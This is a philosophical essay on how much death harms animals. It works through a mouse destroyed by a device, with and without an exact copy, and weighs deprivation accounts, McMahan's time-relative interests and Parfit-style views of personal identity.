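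The example is especially damaging because it does not require the addition that Velleman distrusts. If the two futures are equally long and the cow is better off at every moment of the happy one, we can rank them without deciding how much a second good day adds to the first. Comparing a long life with a short one does require a further assumption, that more good days make a good life better, but this is much weaker than assuming that the value of each day simply adds up. Velleman may be right that nothing about a mouse makes 500 days worth exactly 500 times as much as one, but 500 days could still be worth more than one.

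Bradley also tries to explain why step 3 seemed plausible. Some things are good only because their parts are good. A school class is happy because the children in it are happy, and its happiness can be a good thing even though the class cannot care about anything. The value of a life in which somebody overcomes an early misfortune is different, because it depends on how the parts fit together. Perhaps a creature has to be able to think about its whole life to benefit from that pattern. But a series of good days could still be good for a cow.

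Velleman could object that the happiness of a class is not good *for the class*, so it doesn't show what is good for a cow. This is a real weakness in Bradley's analogy, but the problem applies only to the class. Each child in a class enjoys only her own happiness, whereas the same cow enjoys the grass on Monday and on Tuesday, so both days are good for a single individual.

In a footnote, Velleman allows that a human life spent entirely in semi-conscious inactivity would be worth exactly the sum of its good and bad moments, because it would have almost no story. If moments can add up in that life, it is puzzling why they cannot in a cow's. He might reply that the human being has the capacity to care about a whole life, but someone who has never been fully conscious seems no better able to do so than a cow.

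Step 1 may be false as well. Bradley points out that a cow that walks over to a hill to eat the grass there seems to want something in the future, if only the near future. He also cites DeGrazia's argument that many animals have a sense of time. Browning and Veit find little or no evidence that animals can imagine their own futures or have preferences about staying alive, and they accept that death harms a creature less if it lacks these abilities. But they think death still harms it by taking away good experiences.

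### An operation on a cat

Harman's main target is a common view she calls the Surprising Claim, that causing an animal intense pain needs a justification but killing it painlessly does not. She argues that if hurting animals needs a justification, this must be because animals have moral status and seriously harming anything with moral status needs a justification. Since killing a healthy animal in the prime of life seriously harms it, she concludes that this needs a justification too, even if the animal feels nothing.

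Someone could try to escape this conclusion by saying that painless killing only prevents a benefit. Harman agrees that preventing a benefit is often perfectly all right. If she writes an acquaintance a cheque for $200 on a whim and then tears it up, she has nothing to justify. But a person who makes you deaf also only deprives you of a benefit, and nobody thinks that this is all right. Harman's explanation is that making someone deaf involves physically interfering with them, and so does killing. (She uses "harm" more narrowly than the comparative definition does. By that definition, tearing up the cheque harms the acquaintance, who ends up $200 poorer than she would have been, but this harm needs no justification.)

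A more radical response is that animals have no moral status but the brief stages of their lives do. On this view, a cat is made up of a long series of brief cat stages. Pain matters because it is bad for the stage that feels it. Painless killing harms no stage, because it only prevents later stages from existing.

Harman tests this view on a young cat that will die within a few days, without much discomfort, unless it has an operation. The operation would cause considerable pain for a few days and serious discomfort for a month, but the cat could then have a long and happy life. Most people would agree with her that the operation is permissible. If only the stages mattered, however, the vet would be hurting one being to benefit others, which is not generally permissible. Worse, those others would not exist without the operation. The obvious justification is that the cat that suffers is also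 the cat that gets the long life, but this works only if the cat itself matters.

Harman assumes throughout that we may not hurt one animal merely to benefit another. She recognises that someone could reject this assumption and keep the Surprising Claim, but then our reasons not to hurt animals would be much weaker than the claim suggests.

### What should the vet do?

A similar operation is a good test of both Velleman's view and Belshaw's, although Velleman does not divide cows into stages. Suppose the mouse has an infection that will kill it painlessly in its sleep tonight. A vet can cure the mouse, but only by causing it 20 units of pain today. If she treats it, it will live its 500 days.

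If future good experiences are enough to give the mouse something to lose, the decision is easy. The mouse loses 20 units from the treatment and gains 500, a net gain of 480. Browning and Veit similarly say that a person's favourite meal the day after a painful medical procedure partly makes up for it.

Bramble bases his case for longer lives on new kinds of pleasure, so he would want to know more about the 500 days. He suggests that cows in a green paddock might find such pleasures in their changing relationships with each other, in the seasons, or in watching their offspring grow up. Story's *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle* also emphasises the social lives that death destroys. A mouse alone in a bare cage has fewer sources of new pleasure. Bramble can recommend the treatment if the mouse would still get more than 20 units' worth of new pleasure, but perhaps not otherwise.

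Belshaw's view seems to imply that the vet should let the mouse die, because she would be causing it pain to prevent a death that he thinks is not bad for it in any way that matters. He could reply that the 500 days would benefit the mouse even though losing them would be no misfortune. But if those days are valuable enough to justify hurting the mouse, it is hard to see how depriving it of them by destroying it could be unimportant.

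Velleman's position is more awkward, because it seems to leave the vet without advice about what is best for the mouse. The pain would be bad for the mouse today, and each later day would be good for it at the time. But he cannot say whether the good days make up for the pain, because that would require combining them. A vet who looks only for a moment when the mouse is badly off will find one today if she treats it and none if she lets it die.

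He allows that one moment can be worse for an animal than another, so the vet might try to avoid the worst moments. This would explain why it makes sense to give a dog an injection now to prevent a painful illness next month. But avoiding the worst moments is a way of ranking sequences, which he says a cow's point of view cannot support. By this rule, the vet also should not treat the mouse, since the worst moment in either future is the pain of the treatment.

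Perhaps the vet should instead treat the mouse for an impersonal reason, because 500 good days would make the world better. But she could do even better by letting it die painlessly and breeding another mouse that would have 500 equally good days, which would produce 500 units instead of 480. Anyone who received this advice about a sick pet would think the vet had misunderstood, because they wanted help for that particular animal.

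Belshaw and Velleman could instead accept that the vet should not treat the mouse. This is less outrageous than it might sound, since owners sometimes refuse painful treatment for a pet partly because they cannot explain to it why it is suffering. But owners usually think the answer depends on how much pain the treatment would cause and how much good life would follow. If the mouse loses nothing by dying, these amounts make no difference, and one unit of pain would be reason enough to refuse a treatment that would give it 500 good days, or 5,000. A vet who refused to give a healthy young dog a single life-saving injection because the needle would sting and the dog had no plans would be mistaken about what was good for the dog. This case is a better reason to reject the desire views than any of the examples about unusual people, and it also counts against Velleman, since he cannot say that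 the vet is making that mistake.

### A creature that cannot imagine its replacement

If Belshaw or Velleman were right, the mouse would be unable to care about its future at all, and so would have nothing at stake in any of the three cases. It would make no difference to the mouse whether the device left an empty cage, a newcomer or an exact copy. The mouse's inability to understand replacement would not be the reason. A six-year-old who is looking forward to a summer by the sea has probably never considered that a child exactly like her might go instead, but she still cares about her future, so on these views she has something to lose.

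If good experiences are enough, the mouse can still suffer a loss despite this inability, because it would have enjoyed its 500 days without looking forward to them. Whether the copy in case C prevents that loss depends on whether the copy is the same mouse, not on whether the mouse can think about the matter.

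## How much does a creature with few mental ties to its future lose?

Even if the mouse has 500 good days to lose, losing them may be less bad for it than the same loss would be for a person. McMahan has defended this view, which he calls the time-relative interest account, since *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). An "interest" here is a stake in something, whether or not one cares about it.

The account is meant to solve a problem about very early deaths. If a death is bad in proportion to the good life it takes away, the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist, when the most life lies ahead. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, finds it hard to believe that a 28-week-old foetus suffers a greater misfortune in dying than a teenager does. His explanation is that the life the foetus loses is almost like somebody else's, because the foetus has almost no mental ties to the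 adult it would have become. It has no intentions for that adult, who would not remember being a foetus.

On McMahan's account, an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how strongly the individual is psychologically connected to itself at that time. Someone is connected to her earlier self when she remembers an earlier experience, satisfies a desire she formed earlier, or keeps the same beliefs and character traits. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these connections come in degrees. McMahan follows Parfit in thinking that the connections, rather than identity itself, give someone reason to care about her own future.

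### Multiplying by connection

McMahan does not say how much weight each factor should have. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

**present interest in living on = sum of (value of each future good × connection to oneself at that time)**

The strength of the connection is a number between 0 and 1. *The badness of death and priorities in health* applies the account to whole populations, using a similar scale that runs from no "ownership" to full ownership. On the paper's curve, death is worst around age ten.

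Suppose the mouse's connection to each of its 500 days is 0.1, and a person with forty years left, or 14,600 days, has a connection of 0.8 to each of those days. Suppose also that each day is worth one unit to whoever lives it. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Good days ahead | Connection | Present interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Person | 14,600 | 0.8 | 11,680 |

If we count only the days, the person loses about 29 times as much as the mouse. If we also count the connections, the person loses about 234 times as much. The second ratio depends heavily on the guess about the mouse's connection to its future. If that connection were 0.4, the ratio would fall to about 58.

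A single figure for a creature's connection to its whole future is also too simple, because the connection usually weakens further into the future. The mouse might have a connection of 1 to the next ten days, 0.1 to the 400 after that, and 0 to the last 90. Its interest would still be 50 units, but 10 of them would come from the next ten days. If a cat were going to catch the mouse at the end of those ten days anyway, the mouse would lose 10 units to the device, not 1. On this account, a killing that takes only a little time from an animal is therefore much harder to excuse than it would be with a single figure.

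The mouse is still 500 units worse off if we compare its short life as a whole with the longer one it would have had. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan distinguishes two senses in which something can be worse for an individual. It can make the individual's life as a whole less good, or it can frustrate one of the individual's interests. He thinks the second sense matters much more morally. The 50 units measure the strength of the mouse's interest in its future.

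### Why the interest is not zero

McMahan thinks a creature with no thoughts about its future can still have some stake in it. He appeals to an example from Bernard Williams. Suppose you know that over the next hour some process will erase all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits, while your brain stays conscious throughout, and that someone will then torture your body. It seems rational to fear the torture, although none of your present mental contents will survive. The only remaining link between you and the victim is that you have the same mind, and that seems to be enough for some concern.

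The example works better for pain than for pleasure. Few people would take much comfort beforehand in knowing that their erased mind would have a pleasant afternoon by the sea. McMahan has wavered on this. In 2023 he wrote that sameness of mind supports "only much weaker, if any" concern about future benefits. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* assumes that sameness of mind does not support even a weak interest in continuing to live, but in 2025 he again attributed a very weak one to a conscious foetus.

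The mouse's interest also depends on its mental ties to its future. Tomorrow it will remember where it found food today and still be wary of the same smells. A conscious foetus has hardly any such ties, so the mouse should have a stronger interest in each good day ahead of it than the foetus has.

### Is an early death really a smaller loss?

Bradley rejects the judgement that motivates the account, holding in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008) that death is typically worse for its victim the earlier it occurs. McMahan had argued that if this were true, it would be profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die within seconds of beginning to exist. As Millum (2015) explains in *Age and Death*, Bradley replies that preventing a great harm is not always important. Suppose a doctor cures you of a fatal disease, and ten years later you die of something else that deprives you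 of a further decade. Withholding the cure would have prevented that later loss, but it would not have benefited you. Similarly, preventing a short-lived individual from existing would not give it the years it misses.

Millum accepts this reply but thinks McMahan has a better argument. In 2008 the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths and about 2.5 million other deaths. If people believed that a foetus loses more by dying than an adult does, they would demand far more research into preventing miscarriage. The fact that they don't is good evidence about what they believe but weaker evidence about what a foetus loses, since they may be wrong or may never have thought about it.

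Bradley also suggests that an early death might be a great harm that matters little because the victim has low moral status. On this view, the mouse would lose all 500 units, but a mouse's losses wouldn't count for much. This explanation differs from McMahan's in what it implies about pain. If low status makes the mouse's losses matter less, it should make its pains matter less too, whereas a weak connection to the future has no effect on pain the mouse is feeling now. McMahan can therefore explain why someone might object much more strongly to hurting a mouse than to killing it painlessly. This advantage will matter less to anyone who agrees with Harman that painless killing also needs a serious justification.

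### Pain next year

If weak connections make future pleasure matter less, they should also make future pain matter less. Suppose the mouse has a slow disease that will cause it 200 units of suffering in a year. A vet could prevent this with an operation today that would cause 30 units of pain. The mouse will live out its 500 days either way. With a connection of 0.1, the later suffering counts as only 20 units now, so the operation seems not to be worth it, yet any sensible vet would operate.

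Harman raised this objection using the example of a horse called Tommy. Without treatment for his illness, he will have five comfortable years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then live healthily for another fifteen years. Harman thinks the account wrongly implies that Tommy should not have the surgery. McMahan replies, in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, that the horse's present interests are not the only ones that count. Without the surgery, Tommy will still be alive in five years and will then have a strong interest in not suffering. In the same way, the mouse will have an interest worth the full 200 units next year, which outweighs the 30 units of pain today. *O dano da morte* (2024), a paper in Portuguese, also appeals to future interests to answer three proposed counterexamples.

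This reply is convincing as long as the animal will be alive later whatever we do. McMahan admits in a note that Harman could add the option of killing Tommy painlessly now. Tommy's later interest in avoiding pain would then exist only if we let him live, so the reply would no longer work as it stands. But being able to shoot a horse does not seem to make its future pain matter less.

### When the alternative is death

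McMahan's own example, with illustrative numbers added, makes the difficulty clearer. The mouse will die painlessly tonight unless the vet gives it a drug. The drug would give it a few very pleasant days, worth 30 units in all. After a long period that is neither good nor bad, the mouse would suffer 200 units of unpreventable pain and then die. Its present interests favour the drug, because the pain counts as only 20 units now. But its future would contain 170 units more pain than pleasure, and McMahan agrees that the vet should not save it.

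The account could solve this problem by counting the interest the mouse would have later if the vet saved it. But if possible interests count in full, the account must also count the mouse's possible interest in each of its 500 good days in case A, and it would then give the same answer as the plain deprivation account.

McMahan tries to avoid this by treating suffering and happiness differently. Most people think there is a strong reason not to create a being whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create a being merely because its life would be good. He applies the same asymmetry to the later interests of an existing animal. On his view, possible suffering counts in full even if the animal has only a weak present interest in avoiding it, but possible happiness gives us a reason to keep the animal alive only if the animal has a present interest in that happiness.

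This might seem to imply that it is usually better to let animals die, since every life contains some suffering. McMahan replies that happiness can make up for suffering in a life without being a reason to prolong that life. He compares this with the common view that a couple have no duty to create a happy child, even though the child's happiness can make up for the occasional toothache.

This solves the problem about the drug, but not every similar problem. Suppose that curing the mouse of its fatal infection would cause it 60 units of pain instead of 20. The mouse's interest in its 500 days is 50, so the account seems to imply that we should let it die, even though the cure would leave it 440 units better off overall. McMahan admits that such a result is implausible, but "not highly implausible". He thinks that for an animal with no connections beyond the immediate future, later happiness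 can fully make up for the pain, so saving it is permissible. Giving such an animal a few faint memories could then make it *better* to let it die, which is strange.

### Killing and laming

Suppose somebody lames the mouse, so that each of its 500 days is worth only half a unit. The mouse will be alive on each of those days and will have a full interest in the missing half unit, so it loses 250 units over its life. Killing it frustrates only its present interest, which is 50 units. The account therefore seems to imply that laming the mouse harms it five times as much as killing it. Yet if somebody had to do one or the other, laming would be better by the same account, because the mouse's present interest in a lame life is still worth 25 units.

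McMahan originally welcomed a similar result about human beings. An abortion frustrates only the weak interest of a foetus, but injuring a foetus can frustrate the strong interests of the person it will become. But in the mouse's case, the killer seems to escape heavier blame by removing the only individual who could have had the later interests.

The philosophers Nils Holtug and Hilary Greaves have called the account "actualist", meaning that it counts only interests that exist at some time. McMahan rejects actualism because it cannot guide a choice that will determine who exists, and because it tends to justify whatever one chooses. He thinks the important difference is between suffering and benefits, not between actual and possible interests.

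That does not fully resolve the case of the lame mouse, because the mouse loses a benefit. McMahan admits that explaining why prenatal injury is wrong seems to require giving substantial weight to interests in benefits that might never exist, and that this might also imply a strong reason against abortion. He prefers a compromise on which such interests provide some reason, but a weaker one than present interests do. This might make the reason not to destroy the mouse stronger than its interest of 50 units alone would. But he is unsure whether to add the two reasons together when an animal has a present interest in its future.

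### Broome's doctor and Campbell's circle

The philosopher John Broome argues that the account has incoherent implications. Suppose a doctor has two patients, a newborn and a young adult. Each has a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless the doctor treats it now, and she can treat only one of them. The adult now has a much stronger interest in living beyond that date, but in thirty years the baby will be thirty and have more life ahead than the other patient. On this account, the doctor should apparently treat the adult today and then, if she could, reverse her decision in thirty years. Millum answers that she should compare the interests the patients will have when the disease would kill them, and therefore treat the baby.

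In another objection, Broome represents a life by numbers for how good each period is. A life of (1, −1, 4) is better than one of (1, 1, 1), which is better than a life that ends after the first period. But at the end of the first period, someone with only a weak connection to the third might have no interest in going on to (−1, 4). If the connection were 0.2, the 4 would count as 0.8, which does not outweigh the −1. Broome says that the shortest life therefore comes out better than the best one, which makes the ranking circular. McMahan replies that the account describes what someone has a stake in at a particular time, and does not rank the shortest life above the others. This is a good reply, but it means that we cannot use the account to work out which life is best for the mouse.

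Tim Campbell constructs a circle that is harder to avoid, because it concerns what we ought to do. It involves two people and three possible outcomes:

- X: Alex dies in infancy and Ben lives to 80.
- Y: Alex lives to 30 and Ben lives to 80.
- Z: Alex lives to 70 and Ben dies in infancy.

Y seems better than X, because Alex gets thirty years and Ben loses nothing. If saving a young adult matters more than saving a newborn, Z is better than Y. But X is better than Z, because it is better to save the baby who will live longer. McMahan accepts this circular ranking. He argues that the importance of Alex's years depends on the alternative, since losing forty years at age thirty frustrates a strong interest and dying in infancy does not. He thinks there would be a strong case for Y if all three outcomes were available. A hospital that has to set priorities could reasonably want a theory that doesn't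 rank outcomes in a circle. Campbell's circle does not arise in case A, because the only options there are destroying one mouse and leaving it alone.

### How connected is a mouse?

McMahan suspects that only much simpler animals are completely unconnected to their futures. Among farm animals, he thinks pigs are more connected than cows, and cows more than chickens. He recognises that this is an empirical question but cites no measurements.

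It is unclear how to measure a creature's mental ties to its future. In a passage from *The Ethics of Killing* that Millum quotes, McMahan says that psychological unity depends on how much of a mental life persists, how rich that life is, and how much its earlier and later states refer to each other. An adult mouse might do well on persistence, since its habits and preferences may change less in a year than a small child's. It presumably does much worse on richness and on reference between earlier and later states, since it forms no long-term plans. The strength of the mouse's ties could be 0.1 or 0.4, depending on how we weigh these features.

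Including richness also risks counting the same fact twice. If a mouse's simple mental life already makes each of its days worth less than a person's, we need a further reason to think this simplicity also reduces the mouse's stake in those days.

Philosophers also disagree about human beings. Millum thinks that a normal five-year-old already has most of what is needed for a strong interest in her future, including lasting memories, friendships and sometimes a fear of death. McMahan had put the worst age to die later than that, although he admitted that it might come before adolescence. If philosophers cannot agree on when a child becomes strongly connected to her future, they cannot give a precise figure for a mouse. It seems safer to say that the mouse's interest is more than zero and less than 500.

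### Slaughter on a good farm

An animal's loss can also be small because it had little good life left to lose. Coleman Solis argues this in *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?*, published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, using the example of Annie, a cow who lived pleasantly on a typical humane farm until her slaughter. Solis applies the plain deprivation account and asks what would most probably have happened to her otherwise. Her owners were unlikely to keep her into old age, and few farmers send their animals to sanctuaries. A breakdown at the slaughterhouse might have delayed her death a little, or she might have escaped and fared badly in the wild. Solis concludes that Annie did not lose much.

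Solis is uneasy about this conclusion because it seems implausible that slaughter could matter so little, and suggests that we may need to revise the deprivation account. The same reasoning has odd results for people. If a gunman shoots a healthy woman whom his accomplice would have shot a minute later, her death seems to deprive her of only a minute of life. Most people would say that the two men together took the rest of her life. One could say something similar about Annie, who had so little to look forward to mainly because her owners intended to kill her.

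According to McMahan, beef cattle can live for thirty years or more, but farmers usually kill them at about three. If we compare Annie's death with a long life on the same farm, she loses decades. On his account, the later decades would count for much less than the first few weeks, because her connection to them would be weaker. But he thinks even the pleasure an animal would get from eating over the next month could outweigh the extra pleasure people get from eating its meat instead of a vegetarian meal.

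## Does an exact copy keep whatever the original stood to lose?

If the device destroys the mouse and leaves an empty cage, the mouse loses 500 good days, or an interest in them worth perhaps 50 units if McMahan is right about weak connections. In case C, the copy enjoys those days. If they count as the mouse's own, or are just as good from the mouse's point of view, the mouse loses nothing. If not, the mouse is as badly off as in case A, and the only difference the copy makes is that the owner doesn't notice.

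### Two versions of the teletransporter

Parfit's Teletransporter is case C with a human passenger. The man who steps out on Mars has the traveller's character and intentions, and apparent memories of the traveller's life. In *A Response*, Parfit also describes the Branch-Line Case, in which a newer scanner leaves the traveller unharmed, so he can talk to his copy. During their conversation, the traveller learns that he is about to die. The copy tells him not to be concerned, because the copy will look after his children and write the book he had planned, and perhaps their friends will never know.

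Most people would take little comfort from this. The traveller and his copy are alive at the same time and talking to each other, so they are plainly two men, and one of them will soon be dead. Parfit admits he would find it far easier to believe that the traveller's prospects are nearly as bad as ordinary death, but his theory implies that they are about as good as ordinary survival.

Parfit's theory, which he calls reductionism, is that a person's existence over time consists only of physical and psychological connections. Most of us believe there is also a deep fact about whether a future person will be *me*, which must be wholly true or wholly false. Parfit tries to undermine this belief with a series of imagined operations. In the mildest, surgeons replace 1 per cent of his cells with exact duplicates, and he clearly survives. In the most drastic, they replace all of them, which amounts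 to teletransportation. Parfit thinks that if they replace half, it is an empty question whether the person who wakes up is him or somebody just like him. He compares this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name, the same rules and some of the old members. Once we know those facts, there is nothing left to discover about whether it is the same club.

If there is no deep fact, the copy on Mars lacks only the usual cause of its memories and character, the continued existence of the traveller's brain. Parfit thinks this is no great loss. He claims that identity is not what matters in survival, and that we should care about the psychological connections, which the copy has. His view does not require the copy to be the traveller, which it clearly isn't in the Branch-Line Case.

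He also points out that if destructive copying is about as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than destructive copying. He says that when he manages to convince himself of this, it stuns his concern about his own future for a while. Somebody who agreed with him could conclude either that the mouse loses nothing in case C, because its copy is as good as survival, or that it loses little even in case A, because survival was never worth as much as we thought.

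### Does the mouse survive?

The philosopher Eric Olson thinks that we are organisms, and that an organism lasts as long as its animal functions continue, such as metabolism, breathing and the circulation of blood. The device stops all of these in the mouse. A heart then starts to beat in the copy, but it belongs to a different animal, so on this view the mouse dies in case C. This does not settle whether its death matters. Shoemaker (2016) explains in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* that Olson denies that a theory of identity has to fit our practical concerns. Olson could agree that the mouse is dead and leave open whether the copy has everything worth caring about.

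Unger (2000), in *The Survival of the Sentient*, argues that Olson is wrong about what we and our pets are. He discusses W. R. Carter's example, in which surgeons move the brain of a cat called Felix into the head of another cat, Jefferson, and use tissue from elsewhere to keep Felix's old body alive. Carter thinks it obvious that Felix is still the cat with Felix's old body. Unger thinks that Felix has gone with his brain.

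To support this, he asks the reader to imagine owning a dog called Oscar. Surgeons are about to swap Oscar's brain with that of another dog exactly like him. One of the two resulting dogs will later suffer terribly unless Oscar suffers a smaller pain now. If you care about Oscar, you will choose the smaller pain to protect the dog that gets his brain, but not to protect the dog that keeps only his body. Because the dogs are exactly alike, both will behave the same way after the operation, so your choice must depend on the particular brain and mind that have been Oscar's all along, not on his personality.

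McMahan's account of identity leads to the same conclusion. In *The Ethics of Killing* he holds that each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as enough of the same brain remains able to support consciousness. In case C the device destroys the mouse's brain, and the copy's brain, made of new matter, supports a new mind, so the mouse does not survive. McMahan and Unger both think that this matters. Unger says that if Oscar's mind ceases to exist then so does Oscar, even if a duplicate carries on. McMahan agrees with Parfit that identity itself is not what matters, but he thinks that what does matter requires the same brain to continue, so he cannot treat the copy as a substitute.

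The result is different if psychological continuity is enough, whatever its cause. The mouse's habits and memories produce the copy's through the recording. Some people who hold this view would say that the mouse wakes up as the copy. Others would agree with Parfit that the mouse may be gone but nothing important has been lost. The two groups describe case C differently, but both conclude that the mouse loses nothing.

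### An animal that feels

Olson's view can seem to leave out what matters most about a mouse, its ability to feel. In *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, Hermida tries to account for sentience while keeping the idea that we are animals. The brainstem, at the base of the brain, keeps an animal breathing and its heart beating. According to the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, it also produces the animal's most basic feelings of its own body, which they call the proto-self. If they are right, keeping a complex animal alive and keeping it sentient are partly the same process. Hermida concludes that we are essentially sentient organisms.

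She illustrates this with two imaginary operations. In one, a car crash destroys a woman's entire cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and doctors grow her a new one, much as axolotls, a kind of salamander, regrow parts of theirs. The woman remembers nothing and may have a new personality, but most people would think this far better for her than dying. In the other, surgeons put one patient's cerebrum into another patient's head. The memories move with it, but Hermida thinks the first patient does not, because the recipient's proto-self now experiences them. In her view, survival depends on remaining the same sentient animal rather than on preserving memories.

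Hermida does not discuss copying machines, but her view implies that the mouse dies in case C and that this is a real loss to it. The example of the regrown cerebrum is also more convincing for a mouse than for the woman. She loses her education, her marriage as she knew it and every friend she could recognise, whereas a mouse would have to relearn where the food is.

The neuroscience is less secure. Hermida acknowledges that most neuroscientists do not accept that the brainstem and neighbouring regions are enough for conscious emotion. She cites rats that lost their cortex when very young but later behaved almost normally and even played. Young brains adapt to injury in ways that adult brains may not, so these rats are weak evidence about which parts of the brain an ordinary adult mouse needs in order to feel. This uncertainty does not affect Case C, because the device destroys the whole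 brain.

### What is there for a copy to miss?

A copy seems at first to replace a mouse more fully than it would a person, because a mouse is simpler. Parfit distinguishes our direct concern about our own future, such as the dread of pain, from a derivative concern that comes from caring about other things. For example, a woman may want to stay alive to finish a book or protect her children. A copy could do most of this for her, but perhaps not all of it, since she may want to bring up her daughter herself and would not be satisfied to learn that somebody exactly like her was going to do it. A mouse has no wish of this kind, so a copy would not leave one unfulfilled.

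The copy also inherits every psychological connection the mouse had. Tomorrow it will remember the way to the dish as well as the mouse would have. If the mouse's interest of 50 units depends entirely on such connections, and it doesn't matter what causes them, the copy preserves all 50.

But perhaps these connections are not the mouse's main stake in its future. Williams's example of the erased mind suggested that someone could rationally fear pain after losing all memories, desires and character, simply because the same mind would feel it. A creature with few memories and no plans has little else to connect it to next month. Suppose that 0.07 of the mouse's connection of 0.1 comes from its having the same mind and the other 0.03 from its habits and memories. Suppose too that sameness of mind contributes the same 0.07 to the person whose total connection was 0.8. (McMahan does not divide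 the connection up in this way, and the numbers are invented.) If a copy preserves everything except sameness of mind, the results are:

| | Original's interest | Copy preserves | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 50 | 15 (30%) | 35 |
| Person | 11,680 | 10,658 (91%) | 1,022 |

The person loses more in total, but the mouse loses a much larger share of what it stood to lose. Travelling by being copied might therefore be tolerable for a person but very bad for a mouse. We would expect the reverse if the mouse's simplicity made it easy to replace.

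The 0.07 may be too high. McMahan has gone back and forth on whether sameness of mind gives anyone a reason to care about future benefits, as opposed to future pain. If it doesn't, the mouse's whole interest comes from its habits and memories, and the question is whether these count when they are in a new brain.

Shoemaker holds that our practical concerns depend on whether an experience, action or burden is our own, and that this kind of ownership does not require identity. If he were destroyed in his sleep tonight and a duplicate took his place, he thinks his special concern for himself, his friends and his family could carry over to the duplicate. But he explains this concern by shared memories, values, intentions and goals, and a mouse has few memories and presumably no values. Anticipating an experience as one's own requires much less. Shoemaker suggests that a suitably connected stream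 of awareness might be enough, even for someone who cared about nothing. That is closer to what a mouse has, but it is unclear whether a recording can connect one stream of awareness to another.

Shoemaker also thinks that a duplicate could receive compensation for a burden that the original bore. In the sick mouse example, the vet must cause 20 units of pain to cure the mouse, and her justification is that the mouse itself will get the 500 good days. Suppose she learns that the device will destroy and copy the cured mouse tonight. If the copy's good days can make up for the mouse's pain, this news should not bother her, yet we would expect her to hesitate before going ahead. Her hesitation does not prove that Shoemaker is wrong, but it suggests that many of us do not think the copy's good days compensate the mouse.

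### Killing the mouse an hour later

The Branch-Line Case raises a more serious objection. Suppose the device copies the mouse at midnight without damaging it, and the copy goes to sleep in the next cage. At one o'clock the owner painlessly kills the original, which was healthy and had 500 days ahead of it. This seems to be an ordinary killing. The original was never going to live the copy's days, so the copy's survival does not seem to make up for the days the original lost.

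Now suppose the owner kills the original a little earlier, at half past twelve, then at one minute past, and finally at midnight, in the act of copying. The last of these is case C. The objection is that an earlier death cannot be the harmless one:

1. Killing the mouse at one o'clock deprives it of nearly 500 good days.
2. Killing it at midnight deprives it of the same days and of one hour more.
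3. So killing it at midnight harms it at least as much, even though a copy survives.

The two killings differ partly in how they affect the number of good days in the world, which is separate from the mouse's own loss. If the owner spares the original after copying it, there will be two mice and 1,000 good days, so killing it at one o'clock removes 500 of those days. In case C there will be 500 good days whether or not anybody uses the device. We can remove this difference by supposing that the copy lies lifeless, and that a switch will start its heart if the original dies before dawn but otherwise the copy will never wake. There will then be 500 good days whether or not the owner kills the original at one o'clock, but killing it still seems to take its life away from it.

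One could reject the second premise. Perhaps the mouse becomes the copy if the device destroys the original at midnight, but remains the original if the device leaves it alone. Prompt destruction would then save the mouse, so a technician who saw that the device had failed to destroy the original ought to do so quickly. This is very hard to take seriously. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, allows that a theory of identity might need a rule against branching, because one thing cannot be identical with two. But he considers such a rule ad hoc in a theory of what matters, because one creature could stand in the relation that matters to each of two later ones.

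A follower of Parfit can give a better reply by accepting both premises and denying that the loss is important. Gustafsson quotes Parfit's example of sleeping pills that cause amnesia. Someone who takes such a pill stays awake for an hour, and in the morning remembers nothing of the second half. During that half-hour he is on a psychological branch line that will end when he falls asleep, and the person who wakes up will continue from an earlier point. Nobody thinks of this as a kind of death. The mouse between midnight and one o'clock is in a similar position, because the copy will continue from midnight and only an hour of sleep will disappear. On this reply, the mouse loses at most a twenty-fourth of a unit if it is killed at one o'clock, and nothing if it is killed at midnight.

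The reply stays consistent, but only by treating the later killing as nearly harmless too. It also becomes less convincing as the delay gets longer. Suppose the owner waits a hundred days. Gustafsson reports that Parfit thought a short-lived original has what matters in its relation to its copy, but that two long-lived products of a division do not have it in relation to each other. Gustafsson finds this somewhat arbitrary. With people, one could say that the two lives gradually grow apart as each person makes new friends and changes his mind. Two mice in identical bare cages might differ less after a hundred days than a man and his copy would after a busy week. If growing apart makes the difference, the owner could wait much longer to kill a mouse than to kill a man and still do almost no harm.

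Unger's test with pain also counts against the reply. Suppose you have promised to look after a friend's mouse, and at half past twelve you can protect either the original or the copy from an hour of agony. You would surely break your promise if you protected the copy. A follower of Parfit can partly explain this by saying that the original is more closely connected to its own next hour than to the copy's. But the two animals have been apart for only half an hour, and both slept throughout. If so small a difference keeps the copy's pain from being bad for the original, it is hard to see how the copy's pleasures could replace the original's half an hour later.

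For a mind that ran on a computer, the delay would be routine, because copying need not damage the original, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, expect emulations of whole brains to be easy to copy. (This is Adam Bradley, not the Ben Bradley who wrote about cows.)

### Bodies that replace themselves

A defender of copying can also argue that ordinary survival is no different. Hidalgo, in *You Survive Teletransportation*, argues that our bodies are always destroying and rebuilding themselves, only slowly. He cites the chemist George de Hevesy, who found that over 50 days an adult rabbit replaced between 6.7 and 100 per cent of the atoms in its skeleton, depending on the part. If mice are like rabbits in this respect, the mouse will contain few of its present atoms by the end of its 500 days, yet nobody thinks it will have died along the way.

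Hidalgo compares two ways of travelling to Titan, a moon of Saturn. A spaceship takes a year, which the passenger spends in a coma, on a drug that makes his brain incapable of producing consciousness. By the time he arrives, his metabolism has replaced every atom in his body. A faulty teletransporter also takes a year, gradually dismantling the comatose traveller on Earth and building him up on Titan at the same rate. Either way, the person who arrives has the same memories and entirely new matter. Halfway through, each traveller might be 70 per cent new, and Hidalgo thinks it arbitrary to choose any percentage at which change becomes replacement. He concludes that if the spaceship passenger survives, so does the teletransported traveller.

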